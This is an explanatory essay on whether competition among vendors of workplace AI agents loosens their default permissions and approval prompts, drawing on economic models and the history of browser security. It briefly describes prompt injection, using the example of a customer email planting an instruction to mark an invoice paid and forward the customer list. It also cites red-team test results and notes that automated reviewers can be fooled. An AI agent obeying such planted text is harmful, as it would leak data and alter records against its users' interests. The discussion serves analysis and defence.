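# Does competition to put AI agents in workplace software loosen their safety defaults?

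## What an agent's default settings are, and the claim about competition

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions in other software, such as sending messages or editing files. It differs from a chatbot, which answers a question and stops. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent as working in a loop: it makes a plan, takes a step, looks at the result and revises the plan, until it finishes or needs something from a person.

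Software companies now sell agents for the chat, email, document and coding tools that organisations already use. Microsoft (which owns Teams and Outlook), Google (Gmail and Docs) and Salesforce (Slack) build agents into their own products. AI companies that own no such platform offer agents that work inside other companies' products. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had released an agent called Claude Tag that works inside Slack as a kind of virtual employee. OpenAI's ChatGPT can work in a user's Gmail account. Start-ups sell agents too. The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, an always-on AI teammate* mentions Viktor, which puts AI coworkers into both Slack and Teams.

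All of these products come with defaults, the settings that apply when neither the user nor the administrator (the person who sets an organisation's policy for the software) has chosen one. A default is permissive if it gives the agent more reach, or more freedom to act without asking, than the available alternative. Many people expect competition between vendors to make defaults more permissive, though there are also decent reasons to expect the opposite.

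### One request in a chat channel

Suppose someone on a finance team types "chase the late invoices" to an agent in the team's chat channel. Five settings determine what happens next. Claude Tag is a convenient example because Anthropic has documented in detail how it handles a request.

*Availability* is whether the agent is on for an organisation or a user. With Claude Tag, a company first has to link its Slack workspace to its Anthropic account, and somebody has to add the agent to the channel. By default, anyone in the workspace can then give it work, even without a Claude account, according to Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates*. A stricter vendor could admit only people the administrator has named.

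*Initiative* is whether the agent acts or replies without anyone addressing it. Tagging the agent by name guarantees an answer. According to Anthropic's getting-started guide, the agent may also answer a message that doesn't mention it, if it judges a reply worthwhile, and it keeps reading a thread once it has joined. For example, if someone complains about late payments, the agent could offer help that nobody asked for.

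The account Claude Tag uses depends on where it is working. In a private message, it works through the user's own account, and the results carry that person's name. In a shared channel, it uses its own accounts, which an administrator sets up. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* explains that when several people steer one agent, no single person's permissions are the right ones to borrow. Anthropic acknowledges that a channel member who can't open a code repository can therefore ask the agent to read it, if the channel's settings allow that. Similarly, a colleague with no login for the accounting system could learn from the agent what each customer owes. Neither arrangement is stricter in every respect. An agent acting as the user sees only what that user may see, but that can include a private mailbox. An agent with its own account stays out of private mailboxes but offers everyone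 in the channel the same access.

*Reach* is the set of messages, files and connected systems the agent can read or use. To find the late invoices, it needs the accounting system, and old chat messages might show which customers have already promised to pay. It gets to the accounting system through a connector, a link that lets an agent read from or act in another application. Anthropic's *How agent identity works* describes an agent working in an isolated computing environment that holds no passwords. The agent's requests to outside systems pass through a checkpoint, which blocks any destination the organisation's rules don't allow and attaches the right credential if a rule calls for one. The agent can't find the late invoices without a connector to the accounting system, and if that connector can write as well as read, the agent can also alter the ledger.

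*Authority* is which actions the agent may take without a person's approval. If the agent finds forty customers with overdue invoices, it could draft reminders and wait for approval, or it could send them itself. The difference matters because a reminder can't be unsent if the customer has already paid. An approval prompt is a request that a person allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's chat apps let users mark each kind of action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked, so a user could let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation.

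An agent can do damage through its own mistakes or through prompt injection, in which it treats text planted in a message, file or web page as instructions. One of the forty customers could reply with an email that includes an instruction to mark the invoice as paid and forward the customer list. In August 2026, the software developer Simon Willison distinguished prompt injection from accidents such as deleting the wrong files, and said that injection worried him more. In both cases, the amount of damage depends on the agent's reach and authority. Anthropic points out that attackers have more places to plant text in a more open environment, and that a hijacked agent can do harm in more ways when it has more tools.

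Users and administrators share control over these settings unequally. In Claude Tag, only an owner of the company's account can create a new set of connections for a channel, but ordinary members can schedule recurring jobs that run with the channel's credentials. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, distinguish rules that a vendor applies to everyone from rules that each user sets, and show why the vendor's rules aren't enough on their own. A rule that lets passport details go only to recognised airlines would block a traveller who books through a specialist agency, and would still allow sharing for a traveller who never wants to share them.

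Nearly all agents on the market have some controls of this kind. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production systems as of April 2026 and found that 16 let people limit the agent's scope, 15 asked for approval during a task, and 14 accepted written rules. Vendors differ more in their default settings. Among coding agents, Wang and colleagues contrast Aider, which runs with no isolation, with OpenAI's Codex, which runs in a container cut off from the network. They call the open design frictionless but prone to incidents, and the closed one safe but obstructive.

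### Why the starting position matters

Defaults matter mainly because most people don't review their settings. The best measurement of this comes from web search. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues recruited 2,354 desktop internet users in the United States and tracked their searches through a browser extension. Of these users, 96% used Google for most of their searches. The researchers asked one group to choose a search engine and walked them through setting it up. Only 1.2% of the Google users in that group picked Microsoft's Bing. They offered another group $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left them alone. Among the 81% who took the money, Bing's share of searches was still 66% after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months.

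Nearly half of these people's searches were still going to Bing, which about one Google user in eighty chooses when asked. Inertia explains part of this, since 42% of those who stayed with Bing said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort. But 38% said they now preferred Bing. A default keeps people where they are, and it also gives them experience with a product they would not have looked for.

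The sample was richer and better educated than the country as a whole, and choosing a search engine is a small, private decision, whereas reviewing settings is part of an administrator's job. However, Allcott and colleagues suspect they may have underestimated inertia in the workplace, because participants probably did not enrol on employer-managed computers. There is also direct evidence that firms keep defaults. Ulf Liebe, Jennifer Gewinner and Andreas Diekmann studied two Swiss electricity suppliers that made a slightly more expensive renewable tariff the standard option for about 234,000 households and 9,000 businesses. According to the University of Warwick's *Making green energy the default choice can help tackle climate change*, the share of small and medium-sized firms on the conventional tariff fell from 97% to 23% at one supplier, and 71% were still on the renewable tariff in the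 sixth year. At the other supplier, the conventional share fell from 99.3% to 15.3%. The comparison seems fair for smaller organisations, but a large company's security team presumably reads an agent's settings more closely than a small firm reads its electricity contract.

An agent's defaults also matter because, as Wang and colleagues note, its permissions only widen over time. People click "always allow" to get rid of a prompt, and no mechanism later narrows what they have granted.

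### The claim and its two rivals

The claim that competition loosens defaults rests on the idea that caution makes an agent harder to sell. An agent that stops to ask, or that can't open the accounting system, looks worse in a trial than one that finishes the task without interruption, and the rare disasters that caution would prevent seldom happen during a trial. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, observes that using a second AI model to monitor an agent could double the computing cost, and that companies in competitive markets might therefore cut monitoring to undercut each other on price. The paper raises this as a possibility, without data. Anthropic's advice to Claude Tag customers also shows the appeal of wide access. Anthropic says the teams that get the most from the agent grant generous access from the start,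 but a few lines later it recommends extending access one deliberate grant at a time.

The opposite view is that competition tightens defaults, because the customers are businesses and businesses pay for safety. Both tendencies were visible in the rush that followed OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework with few guardrails that became popular early in 2026. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (March 2026) describes Anthropic, Nvidia, Perplexity and others fast-tracking agents in response, which fits the claim that competition loosens defaults. It also reports that Nvidia offered services to make OpenClaw more secure and that Perplexity presented itself to businesses as the safer alternative. These are sales pitches, though, and a product marketed as secure can still ship with everything turned on by default.

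This optimistic view also assumes that buyers want caution, which Shavit and colleagues give a reason to doubt. A software firm that believes its competitor is using coding agents without supervision may feel it has to do the same, even if every firm would rather go slower. Firms in that position would ask for looser settings, and a vendor eager to please them would agree.

A third explanation is that approval prompts disappear because they work badly, not because of competition. Wang and colleagues describe a single coding task setting off dozens of prompts, one for each file change or command. Forty invoices would mean forty prompts, and probably nobody would read the thirtieth. After seeing many prompts, people start accepting them without reading them, a habit called approval fatigue. Anthropic concedes that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts, and Willison thinks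 that asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't produce safe behaviour. If this explanation is right, a monopolist would drop the prompts too, and would probably replace them with automated review, in which a separate AI model, instead of a person, allows or blocks the agent's actions.

It is disputed whether that replacement is any safer. Wang and colleagues argue that people remain indispensable, partly because planted text that fools the agent may also fool the reviewing model. Michael and Roesner, who tried five agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026, complain that users mostly had to choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer they had little control over. The fatigue explanation accounts for changes in authority, but not for why a vendor would switch an agent on for everybody or connect it to more systems.

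### Four observations that would tell them apart

1. **Defaults loosen as rivals enter.** If competition is the cause, settings should widen after a competitor launches. If business buyers reward safety, they should tighten. If fatigue is the cause, prompts should go when vendors learn that people ignore them, or when a substitute is ready, whoever else is in the market. Timing alone is weak evidence, though, because the agents are improving over the same months. Anthropic estimates that the length of task an agent can reliably finish has been doubling about every four months, and a more reliable agent might deserve more freedom with no rival in sight.

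2. **Challengers loosen more than leaders.** A newcomer has few customers to lose and needs to stand out, so under the first claim it should take more risks than Microsoft or Google. If safety sells, newcomers should be the stricter ones, as Perplexity said it was. Fatigue affects everyone's users alike and gives no reason to expect a difference.

3. **Defaults are tighter where buyers bear the harm and can compare products.** A company whose own files an agent deletes will remember it at renewal time. A customer whose details leak through a supplier's agent never chose the agent, and that cost is what economists call an externality. Comparison is hard even for the careful buyer: Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that no rigorous standard way existed to compare agents' resistance to prompt injection. If defaults do follow this pattern, competition works in both directions and the conditions of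 sale determine which one wins. The fatigue explanation predicts no such pattern.

4. **Loosening comes without matching safety evidence.** A vendor that drops prompts because it has something better should be able to publish tests of the replacement. If prompts vanish and no tests appear, pressure to win customers becomes the likelier reason. Some testing of the right kind does exist. Anthropic commissioned a firm called Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen, on its own Claude Code and on OpenAI's Codex, and Willison quotes the company reporting that none of 720 attempts succeeded against its Claude Fable 5 model. That is evidence about planted instructions, from a test that one of the two competitors paid for. It doesn't show how often the same agent, left to itself, deletes the wrong file.

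## What economic models predict

*Why Information Security is Hard*, a short 2001 paper by the University of Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, sets out most of the economic reasons to expect permissive defaults. Anderson used microeconomics to argue that perverse incentives were at least as much to blame for insecure software as the technical problems many people blamed at the time. His later history of the field, *Security Economics*, describes its first workshop in June 2002 and its growing influence on policy.

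Economists have since built formal models of AI companies specifically. Their predictions differ on whether competition helps or harms safety, mostly because the models use different assumptions about whether a safer product gains or loses customers.

### Shipping first and securing later

Anderson begins with how software markets work. Software has network effects, meaning that a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people or developers use it. It also has high fixed costs and low marginal costs. The first copy may cost millions and the next almost nothing, so competition on price alone drives prices towards zero. Customers also face switching costs, the money, time or data they lose by moving to a rival.

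All of this favours a single dominant firm and makes entering the market early very valuable. A vendor that releases a more secure product a year late may find that customers have already chosen a competitor. Anderson quotes the so-called Microsoft philosophy, "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and calls it perfectly rational in such a market.

Security can also drive away the developers a platform needs. Windows NT, Microsoft's operating system for businesses, came with access controls, but most applications ran with full administrator rights, so the controls often did nothing. Anderson argues that mandatory security would have made work harder for application developers, whose products made Windows worth buying. Microsoft left much of the cost of support to users instead.

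*Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2002) gives a more general account of why a platform would favour one group over another. It studies businesses that need two groups of customers at once, such as payment cards, which need both shoppers and shops. In its basic model, the volume of business is the share of buyers willing to take part multiplied by the share of sellers willing to do so. A monopoly platform therefore sets its two prices so that a small increase in either would reduce business by the same amount. If developers are quicker than users to leave over a small increase, the platform charges developers less and users more. Makers of operating systems did roughly this by giving developers tools and support and earning their money from the people who bought the system.

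The model covers prices, not security. But a security review or a compulsory approval prompt takes effort from developers, which makes it similar to a fee. A chat platform that wants many agents and connectors therefore has a reason to keep these requirements light and let its customers' administrators set restrictions.

Competition between platforms complicates this. Rochet and Tirole find that when one side of a market uses several platforms at once, the platforms compete harder for the other side. For example, if most American Express customers also carry a Visa card, a cut in Visa's fees tempts shops to refuse American Express. Viktor, the start-up mentioned earlier, already sells its agents in both Slack and Teams. If most agent developers do the same, the platforms should compete harder for organisations, some of which want tight controls. If most organisations run both platforms, the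 platforms should instead compete harder for developers, who generally want fewer checks.

Anderson's account doesn't fit agents perfectly, because running an agent costs money every time. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues note in *The Coasean Singularity?* that training a large AI model is mostly a fixed cost, while operating agents is mostly a variable one. A security feature in Windows cost almost nothing per copy once Microsoft had written it. Automated review of an agent's actions uses computing power on every task, a concern Shavit and colleagues raised about monitoring, so price competition affects this kind of safety more directly than it affected Windows security. But the vendor of an online agent can change a default for every customer overnight, so "version 3" can arrive much sooner if the vendor is willing to annoy customers who have built their work around the loose setting.

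### Safety that buyers can't see

Buyers can reward secure products by paying more for them only if they can tell which products are secure. Anderson applies the economist George Akerlof's model of the used car market to software. Suppose there are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, so only bad ones come to market. Buyers notice, and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a software vendor that spends more on security can't charge for it if buyers can't tell that its product is more secure.

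Administrators can often see an agent's settings, such as whether it asks before sending email. It is much harder for them to know how often an agent that doesn't ask will send the wrong email, and they are unlikely to find out in a short trial.

Independent evaluation is the usual remedy, but Anderson thought the industry practised it badly. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products, the vendor chose and paid the evaluator, so vendors had a reason to shop around for whoever would ask the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases, and the scheme had worked satisfactorily in none of them. The same concern applies, though less strongly, to the prompt-injection tests that Anthropic commissioned. Shahidi and colleagues expect strong demand for reliable information about how agents perform, and expect buyers to worry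 that vendors will game the benchmarks.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) reports general agreement in the product safety literature that market forces give companies a reason to make products safe, but that companies invest too little in safety when buyers can't learn how likely or how costly failures are. It adds that a company with inaccurate information about its own product will also miss the level of safety its customers want. This seems likely with agents, since vendors are still learning how their products fail.

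A careful vendor may not profit from telling buyers about its competitors' loose settings. Gabaix and Laibson explain why in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), using the example of a cheap printer with expensive ink. Buyers who think ahead will guess that a hidden ink price is high, and if all buyers did this, the seller would gain nothing by hiding it. But some buyers don't think ahead. An honest competitor could warn them about the ink price. If the ink has a close substitute, though, they can then buy the cheap printer and use the substitute, so the competitor wins no customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing, and they find that hidden costs can survive in highly competitive markets, even when advertising is free.

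An administrator who hears that an agent has permissive defaults can likewise keep the agent and tighten its settings instead of switching vendors. The permissive vendor then keeps both its careful customers, who change the defaults, and its careless ones, who don't. This works only if the stricter settings exist and are easy to find. If the product has no way to restrict the agent, careful customers have to leave, and a stricter competitor can profit from pointing out the problem. Unlike a printer company, which makes money on every cartridge, an agent's vendor makes nothing from an accident. It gains only because permissive defaults make the product easier to sell.

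### A game with two vendors

A simple game can illustrate the main forces. Two vendors sell similar agents and share profits of 100. Each chooses strict or permissive defaults without knowing the other's choice. If they choose alike, they earn 50 each. If only one is permissive, it wins customers with the smoother product and earns 65, while the other earns 35.

Each vendor that uses permissive defaults also causes an expected loss of 30, through harms such as deleted files and leaked data. The vendor bears a share *s* of this loss, for example in refunds and cancelled contracts, and other people bear the rest. The numbers are invented. The first number in each cell below is A's profit.

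| | B is strict | B is permissive |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 50, 50 | 35, 65 − 30*s* |
| **A is permissive** | 65 − 30*s*, 35 | 50 − 30*s*, 50 − 30*s* |

If B is strict, A earns 50 by being strict and 65 − 30*s* by being permissive, so being permissive earns more when 30*s* is less than 15, which means *s* is below 0.5. If B is permissive, A earns 35 by being strict and 50 − 30*s* by being permissive, so being permissive again earns more when *s* is below 0.5. Permissive is therefore the better choice whatever the competitor does when *s* is below 0.5, and strict is when *s* is above 0.5. Economists call such a choice dominant.

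At *s* = 0.2, each vendor bears 6 of the 30 units of harm it causes. Both choose permissive defaults and each ends up with 44, although each would have had 50 if both had been strict. Neither can fix this alone, because a vendor that tightened its defaults by itself would drop from 44 to 35. Compared with both being strict, the two vendors together lose 12, while their customers and third parties lose 48.

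Each vendor would gain 30*s* from a binding agreement to be strict, which is 6 at *s* = 0.2 and nothing at *s* = 0. Vendors that bear less of the harm therefore have less reason to want common rules.

Some empirical evidence suggests that it matters who bears the loss. In the United States, when a customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson reports that banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. This compares only a few countries, which differ in other ways, but the effect is in the direction the game predicts.

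The other important number is the 15 that a vendor gains by being the only permissive one, and its real value for workplace agents is unknown. Online advertising suggests how large such a gain can be. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust & Privacy* cites an estimate by the UK competition authority that firms earn around 70% less revenue if they forgo ads based on personal profiles while their competitors use them. The article concludes that more competition improves privacy only when firms' incentives match their users' interests. Workplace software is a more hopeful case because the organisation using it is also paying for it.

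#### When buyers can see the risk

If buyers learn enough about safety that some of them avoid the permissive agent, a lone permissive vendor takes only 55 and leaves 45 for its rival. Its gain shrinks from 15 to 5, so permissive defaults are more profitable only if *s* is below one sixth. At *s* = 0.2, both vendors would choose strict defaults. If buyers dislike the risk so much that the lone permissive vendor takes 45 and leaves 55, both vendors would choose strict defaults even if they bore none of the loss.

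However, informed buyers will mostly care about their own losses. Suppose the vendor bears 6 of the 30, its customers bear 12, and outsiders bear 12. If the customers foresee their 12 and demand an equal price cut, the vendor effectively bears 18, or 60% of the loss, and strict defaults are its better choice. If the customers bear only 6 and outsiders bear 18, the vendor effectively bears 12, or 40%, and both vendors would stay permissive even if every customer were perfectly informed.

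#### When the market isn't fixed

The game has a single turning point at 0.5 because one vendor's gain is always the other's loss. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a two-player race that is not zero-sum. In its simplest version, each player either always develops safely or always develops unsafely, and an unsafe player may lose its winnings. If that risk is below about 52%, the only stable outcome is for both players to be unsafe. If it is above about 92%, the only stable outcome is for both to be safe. Between those thresholds, both outcomes are stable, and each player does best by copying the other. A market like that could stay strict for years because it began strict, and one vendor loosening its defaults might be enough to make the others follow.

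Assuming a fixed market also guarantees the conclusion that competition causes permissive defaults. A monopolist with the same 100 in profits would have no rival to win customers from, so it would choose strict defaults as long as it bore any of the loss. But permissive agents may be more useful and so attract new customers. Suppose total profits rise to 120 when both vendors are permissive. At *s* = 0.2, each earns 60 − 6 = 54, which is more than the 50 each would earn if both were strict. A monopolist running both products would also choose permissive defaults, since 120 − 12 = 108 is more than 100. Outsiders and customers would still bear 48 of the loss, even without competition. A permissive default therefore isn't by itself evidence of competitive pressure.

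### Races to build advanced AI

The best-known model of safety and competition in AI describes a contest with much higher stakes than the one over workplace software. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

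A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a competitor's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth the safety level times *e*. But the cut also adds risk if the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n* when there are *n* teams. The gain and the added risk balance when safety equals μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure is above 1.

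With μ = 1 and hostility *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If the two teams are half as hostile (*e* = 0.5), they choose full safety and the risk disappears.

However, adding competitors can reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams are the ones that cut safety. When capability matters a lot, having more teams makes it less likely that a weak one wins. With *e* = 0.5 and capability weighted heavily (μ = 5), the paper's formula gives a 3% risk for two teams and about 1.3% for five. With μ = 1, adding teams raises the risk instead, from 56% for two to 72% for five.

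Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that risk can increase when teams know more about each other's capabilities. With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is zero if nobody knows any capabilities, 33% if each team knows its own, and 42% if everyone knows everyone's. A team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to take fewer safety precautions. This result doesn't justify hiding safety information from buyers, since the model has no buyers and the information is about the strength of the competition. The result also doesn't hold in every model. In a two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh, hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

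The model's race is a poor match for the market for workplace agents. The race happens once, it has a single winner, and a disaster ruins everybody. An agent vendor that comes second still has customers, and it can tighten a setting after an accident. Two of the model's ideas probably still apply to this market. If one agent is far more capable than the rest, its vendor can be careful, because a few approval prompts won't lose it many sales. A weak vendor that knows it is weak has the most reason to cut safety, which fits the suggestion that challengers loosen their defaults more than leaders do.

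In newer race models, firms can show more restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment, from a full pause to a full race. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing themselves and racing are both stable outcomes. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing. But a race remains possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as development.

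*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* splits the causes of racing into impatience, harm that falls on others, and the contest itself. Only the contest requires a competitor. A monopoly vendor of workplace agents would still prefer money now to money later, and others would still bear some of the harm it caused, so we should expect it to be less cautious than society would like.

### A model in which competition improves safety

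*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a market where competition makes firms invest more in safety. A single provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, which use it in their own businesses. Tsoy's example is travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking damages its agency's reputation, so the agencies want a safer model.

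The game has four steps:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety training.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and prices adjust until everything sells.

Everybody looks ahead, so Tsoy solves the game backwards from the last step.

A firm's cost for each unit it sells is *c* = *a* + *b*/*n*^β. Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* sets the size of the accident costs that training can reduce, and *n* is the effective amount of safety training data. The exponent β sets how quickly these costs fall as the data grows. If β is one half, a firm needs four times as much data to halve its accident costs, and sixteen times as much to cut them to a quarter. The provider's data helps every firm, but counts for less than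 a firm's own data because it is less specific to that firm's work.

#### Why the competing firms invest more

A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can produce more, and some of its new sales come from competitors. Those sales raise the firm's own profit by more than they raise the industry's combined profit, because the competitors lose them. Each firm therefore invests more in safety than it would if all the firms were maximising their combined profit.

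If β is 1 and the firms' products are halfway between unrelated and identical, Tsoy's formulas give a level of safety with two firms that is about 15% above the level that would maximise industry profit. With five firms, it is about 53% above.

In this same example, each firm's level of safety falls by about 17% when the number of firms goes from two to five. Each firm sells less, so it has less to gain from making each sale cheaper. The gap between this level and the one that would suit the industry widens only because the industry's level falls even faster. The trend reverses when there are very many firms, because the provider's training then benefits so many customers that it is worth doing all of it upstream.

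Industry profit is also a weak standard for safety because it leaves out the harm that accidents do to the public, except where that harm leads to fines or lost reputation for the firms.

#### Why the provider may invest too little

The provider pays for safety training before it negotiates fees. The training makes the model more valuable to every firm, but the provider gets only part of that value. If it splits the gains evenly with its customers, it pays the full cost of the training for half the benefit. With subscription fees and a provider whose data transfers moderately well (an exponent of one half in Tsoy's formula), it invests about a quarter of what would maximise industry profit. The customers would all be better off paying the provider to invest more, but each bargains separately.

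In that example, the firms make up the difference with their own training, and the final product is just as safe. Defaults probably wouldn't work this way, because many administrators would keep the vendor's loose settings.

#### How well the model fits workplace agents

In Tsoy's model, a single provider supplies AI to firms that compete with each other. An appendix adds more providers, and investment in safety stays the same, but it matches firms with providers before anything else happens, at random in the simplest version. No provider can win a customer by being stricter or looser than another, so the model leaves out the kind of competition in dispute. It applies better to a start-up that builds an agent on someone else's AI model, since the start-up competes for customers and suffers when its agent causes damage.

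Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, and assumes that AI doesn't let one firm drive the others out of the market. That omission matters little for a deleted spreadsheet, but more for a flaw that exposes thousands of organisations at once. The assumption fits poorly with Anderson's account, in which firms ship early because they hope to dominate the market.

Tsoy's most important assumption is that safety never makes the AI less useful. Tsoy reasons that *a* already reflects the best balance between safety and usefulness, and that more training data only helps the firm get closer to it. That is reasonable for teaching a chatbot not to give legal advice, but it doesn't fit approval prompts well, because each one takes up somebody's time. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to use agents even for somewhat worse decisions if the agents save enough effort, and every prompt reduces the effort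 saved.

Suppose an approval prompt reduces a customer's expected accident losses by $3 per task and takes $2 of an employee's time. This saves the customer $1 per task, so a vendor that turns the prompt on by default should win customers, as in Tsoy's model. If the prompt takes $5 of the employee's time instead, customers go to the vendor that leaves it off, as in the two-vendor game. Approval fatigue makes the second case more likely, because a prompt that nobody reads saves much less than $3.

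This suggests that competition could give vendors a reason to cut the protections that interrupt people and to improve the ones that work in the background, such as training an agent to resist prompt injection, if buyers can tell the difference.

### Harm to people outside the market

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about competition than Tsoy is. In the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit on AI safety, they write that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first, and that delaying a release for more testing can lose a firm market share. They add that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence on how well these work over the long term is limited.

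This argument is mostly theoretical. The 2025 edition listed high fixed costs, low marginal costs and network effects as causes, nearly the same list as Anderson's, and acknowledged a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. It also noted that releasing a risky model could damage a company's reputation, which might be a stronger incentive in the long run than the pressure to move quickly. Both editions are about the developers of general-purpose AI, and neither measures how vendors set the defaults of workplace agents.

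Bengio and colleagues disagree with Tsoy largely because they count different people's losses. In Tsoy's model, firms pay for their own accidents, so they want fewer of them. Bengio and colleagues emphasise harms that are delayed, spread over many people or hard to trace, and that often fall on people who had no part in the sale, such as customers whose details leak through a supplier's agent. Unless those customers can trace the leak to the supplier, their losses won't affect anybody's choice of settings.

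## Browser security from 1995 to the 2010s

Like an AI agent, a web browser opens material written by strangers, and its default settings determine what that material can do on the user's computer. Between 1995 and the early 2010s, the browser market went from competition between two companies to a near-monopoly and then back to open competition. If competition loosens defaults, browsers should have been safest during the near-monopoly.

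### Netscape against Internet Explorer

Netscape released Navigator, the first widely popular commercial browser with a graphical interface, in December 1994. Microsoft followed with Internet Explorer in July 1995. In 1998 the US government and a group of states sued Microsoft in the US District Court for the District of Columbia for illegally protecting its Windows monopoly. The trial made many of the company's internal emails public. According to the court's *Findings of Fact*, Navigator's share of browser use fell from above 70% in early 1996 to around 50% in late summer 1998, while Internet Explorer's rose from about 5% to about 50%.

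Microsoft wanted browser share to protect Windows, not to earn revenue from browsers. Programmers could write applications that ran on Netscape's Navigator instead of directly on Windows, and if enough did, customers could leave Windows without losing their applications. The U.S. Department of Justice quoted a warning from Bill Gates, Microsoft's founder, that Netscape's 70% share let it determine which extensions to the web would catch on. Paul Maritz, a senior vice president, told staff that browser share was "job #1". Microsoft gave its browser away, increased the team working on it from five or six developers to more than a thousand, and paid the internet provider AOL a bounty for every subscriber it converted to Microsoft's browser.

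Both companies added features quickly, and Microsoft's ActiveX was one of the riskiest. O'Reilly's *ActiveX and Authenticode* explains that a web page could tell the browser to download a small program, called a control, and run it. Many controls did something simple, such as play an animation, but a control could also scan the hard drive or turn off the computer. The browser could check a control's digital signature before running it. The signature identified the publisher and showed that nobody had altered the program since it was signed, but it didn't limit what the program could do. In effect, once a user had approved an author, that author's program could do anything the user could.

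In the autumn of 1996, a programmer named Fred McLain demonstrated the danger with Internet Exploder, a control that ran for ten seconds and then shut down Windows 95. He signed it with a certificate from VeriSign, a company that vouched for software publishers. VeriSign revoked the certificate after several weeks of argument, but Internet Explorer 3.0 couldn't check whether a certificate had been revoked, so the control kept working until people upgraded.

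A few months later, the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' group, showed on television how to steal money with ActiveX. Weber-Wulff (1997) relays a newspaper's account of the attack in *Electronic Funds Transfer without stealing PIN/TAN*. When the victim visits a web page, an ActiveX control looks for Quicken, a personal finance program, and adds a payment to its list of pending transfers. The extra payment goes through when the victim next sends the list to the bank with a valid security code. Weber-Wulff discussed remedies with a class in Berlin. Asking for a separate code for each payment would take too long, because many small companies paid their bills in batches. The only solution the class found was to stop browsers from running any control without express permission, which would have defeated part of the purpose of ActiveX.

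American Banker's *Internet Banking Hits Another Security Snag* reports Microsoft's reply that a default setting already protected users from anonymous programs. So the default could have been looser, but it would not have stopped McLain's program, because he had signed it.

#### Did competition cause this?

The timing and the emails fit the claim that competition loosens defaults. The court also found that consumers chose software by what it did and generally lacked the information to judge how it was built, which is the problem Anderson described. Users could easily see that a control made a web page more useful, but the missing limits on it were hard to notice.

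However, some of Microsoft's competitors did market their products as safer. Sun Microsystems promoted its Java language partly on the grounds that Java programs ran in a sandbox, a restricted environment that kept them away from the rest of the computer. Netscape's browser didn't run ActiveX controls, which became a selling point in March 2001, after VeriSign had issued certificates in Microsoft's name to an impostor. The CERT Coordination Center (2001), which tracks software flaws, published Netscape's statement that its users were not vulnerable to attacks using signed controls.

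Neither example is very encouraging. American Banker reported in 1997 that programmers at Sun and Netscape were already working on letting Java programs read and write files on the hard drive, so the stricter product was under pressure to loosen too. Netscape had lost most of its users by 2001, but the court blamed its decline largely on Microsoft's control over which browser came with a new computer, so the loss doesn't prove that users were indifferent to security.

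The clearest link between the rivalry and weaker security is Microsoft's decision to build the browser into Windows. James Allchin, a senior Microsoft executive, argued in December 1996 that copying Netscape's features would not be enough to win and that the company had to make more use of Windows. Microsoft put browser and operating system code in the same files. Windows 98 had no way to uninstall Internet Explorer, although the computer maker Gateway had asked for one, and in some situations it opened Internet Explorer even if the user had chosen another browser.

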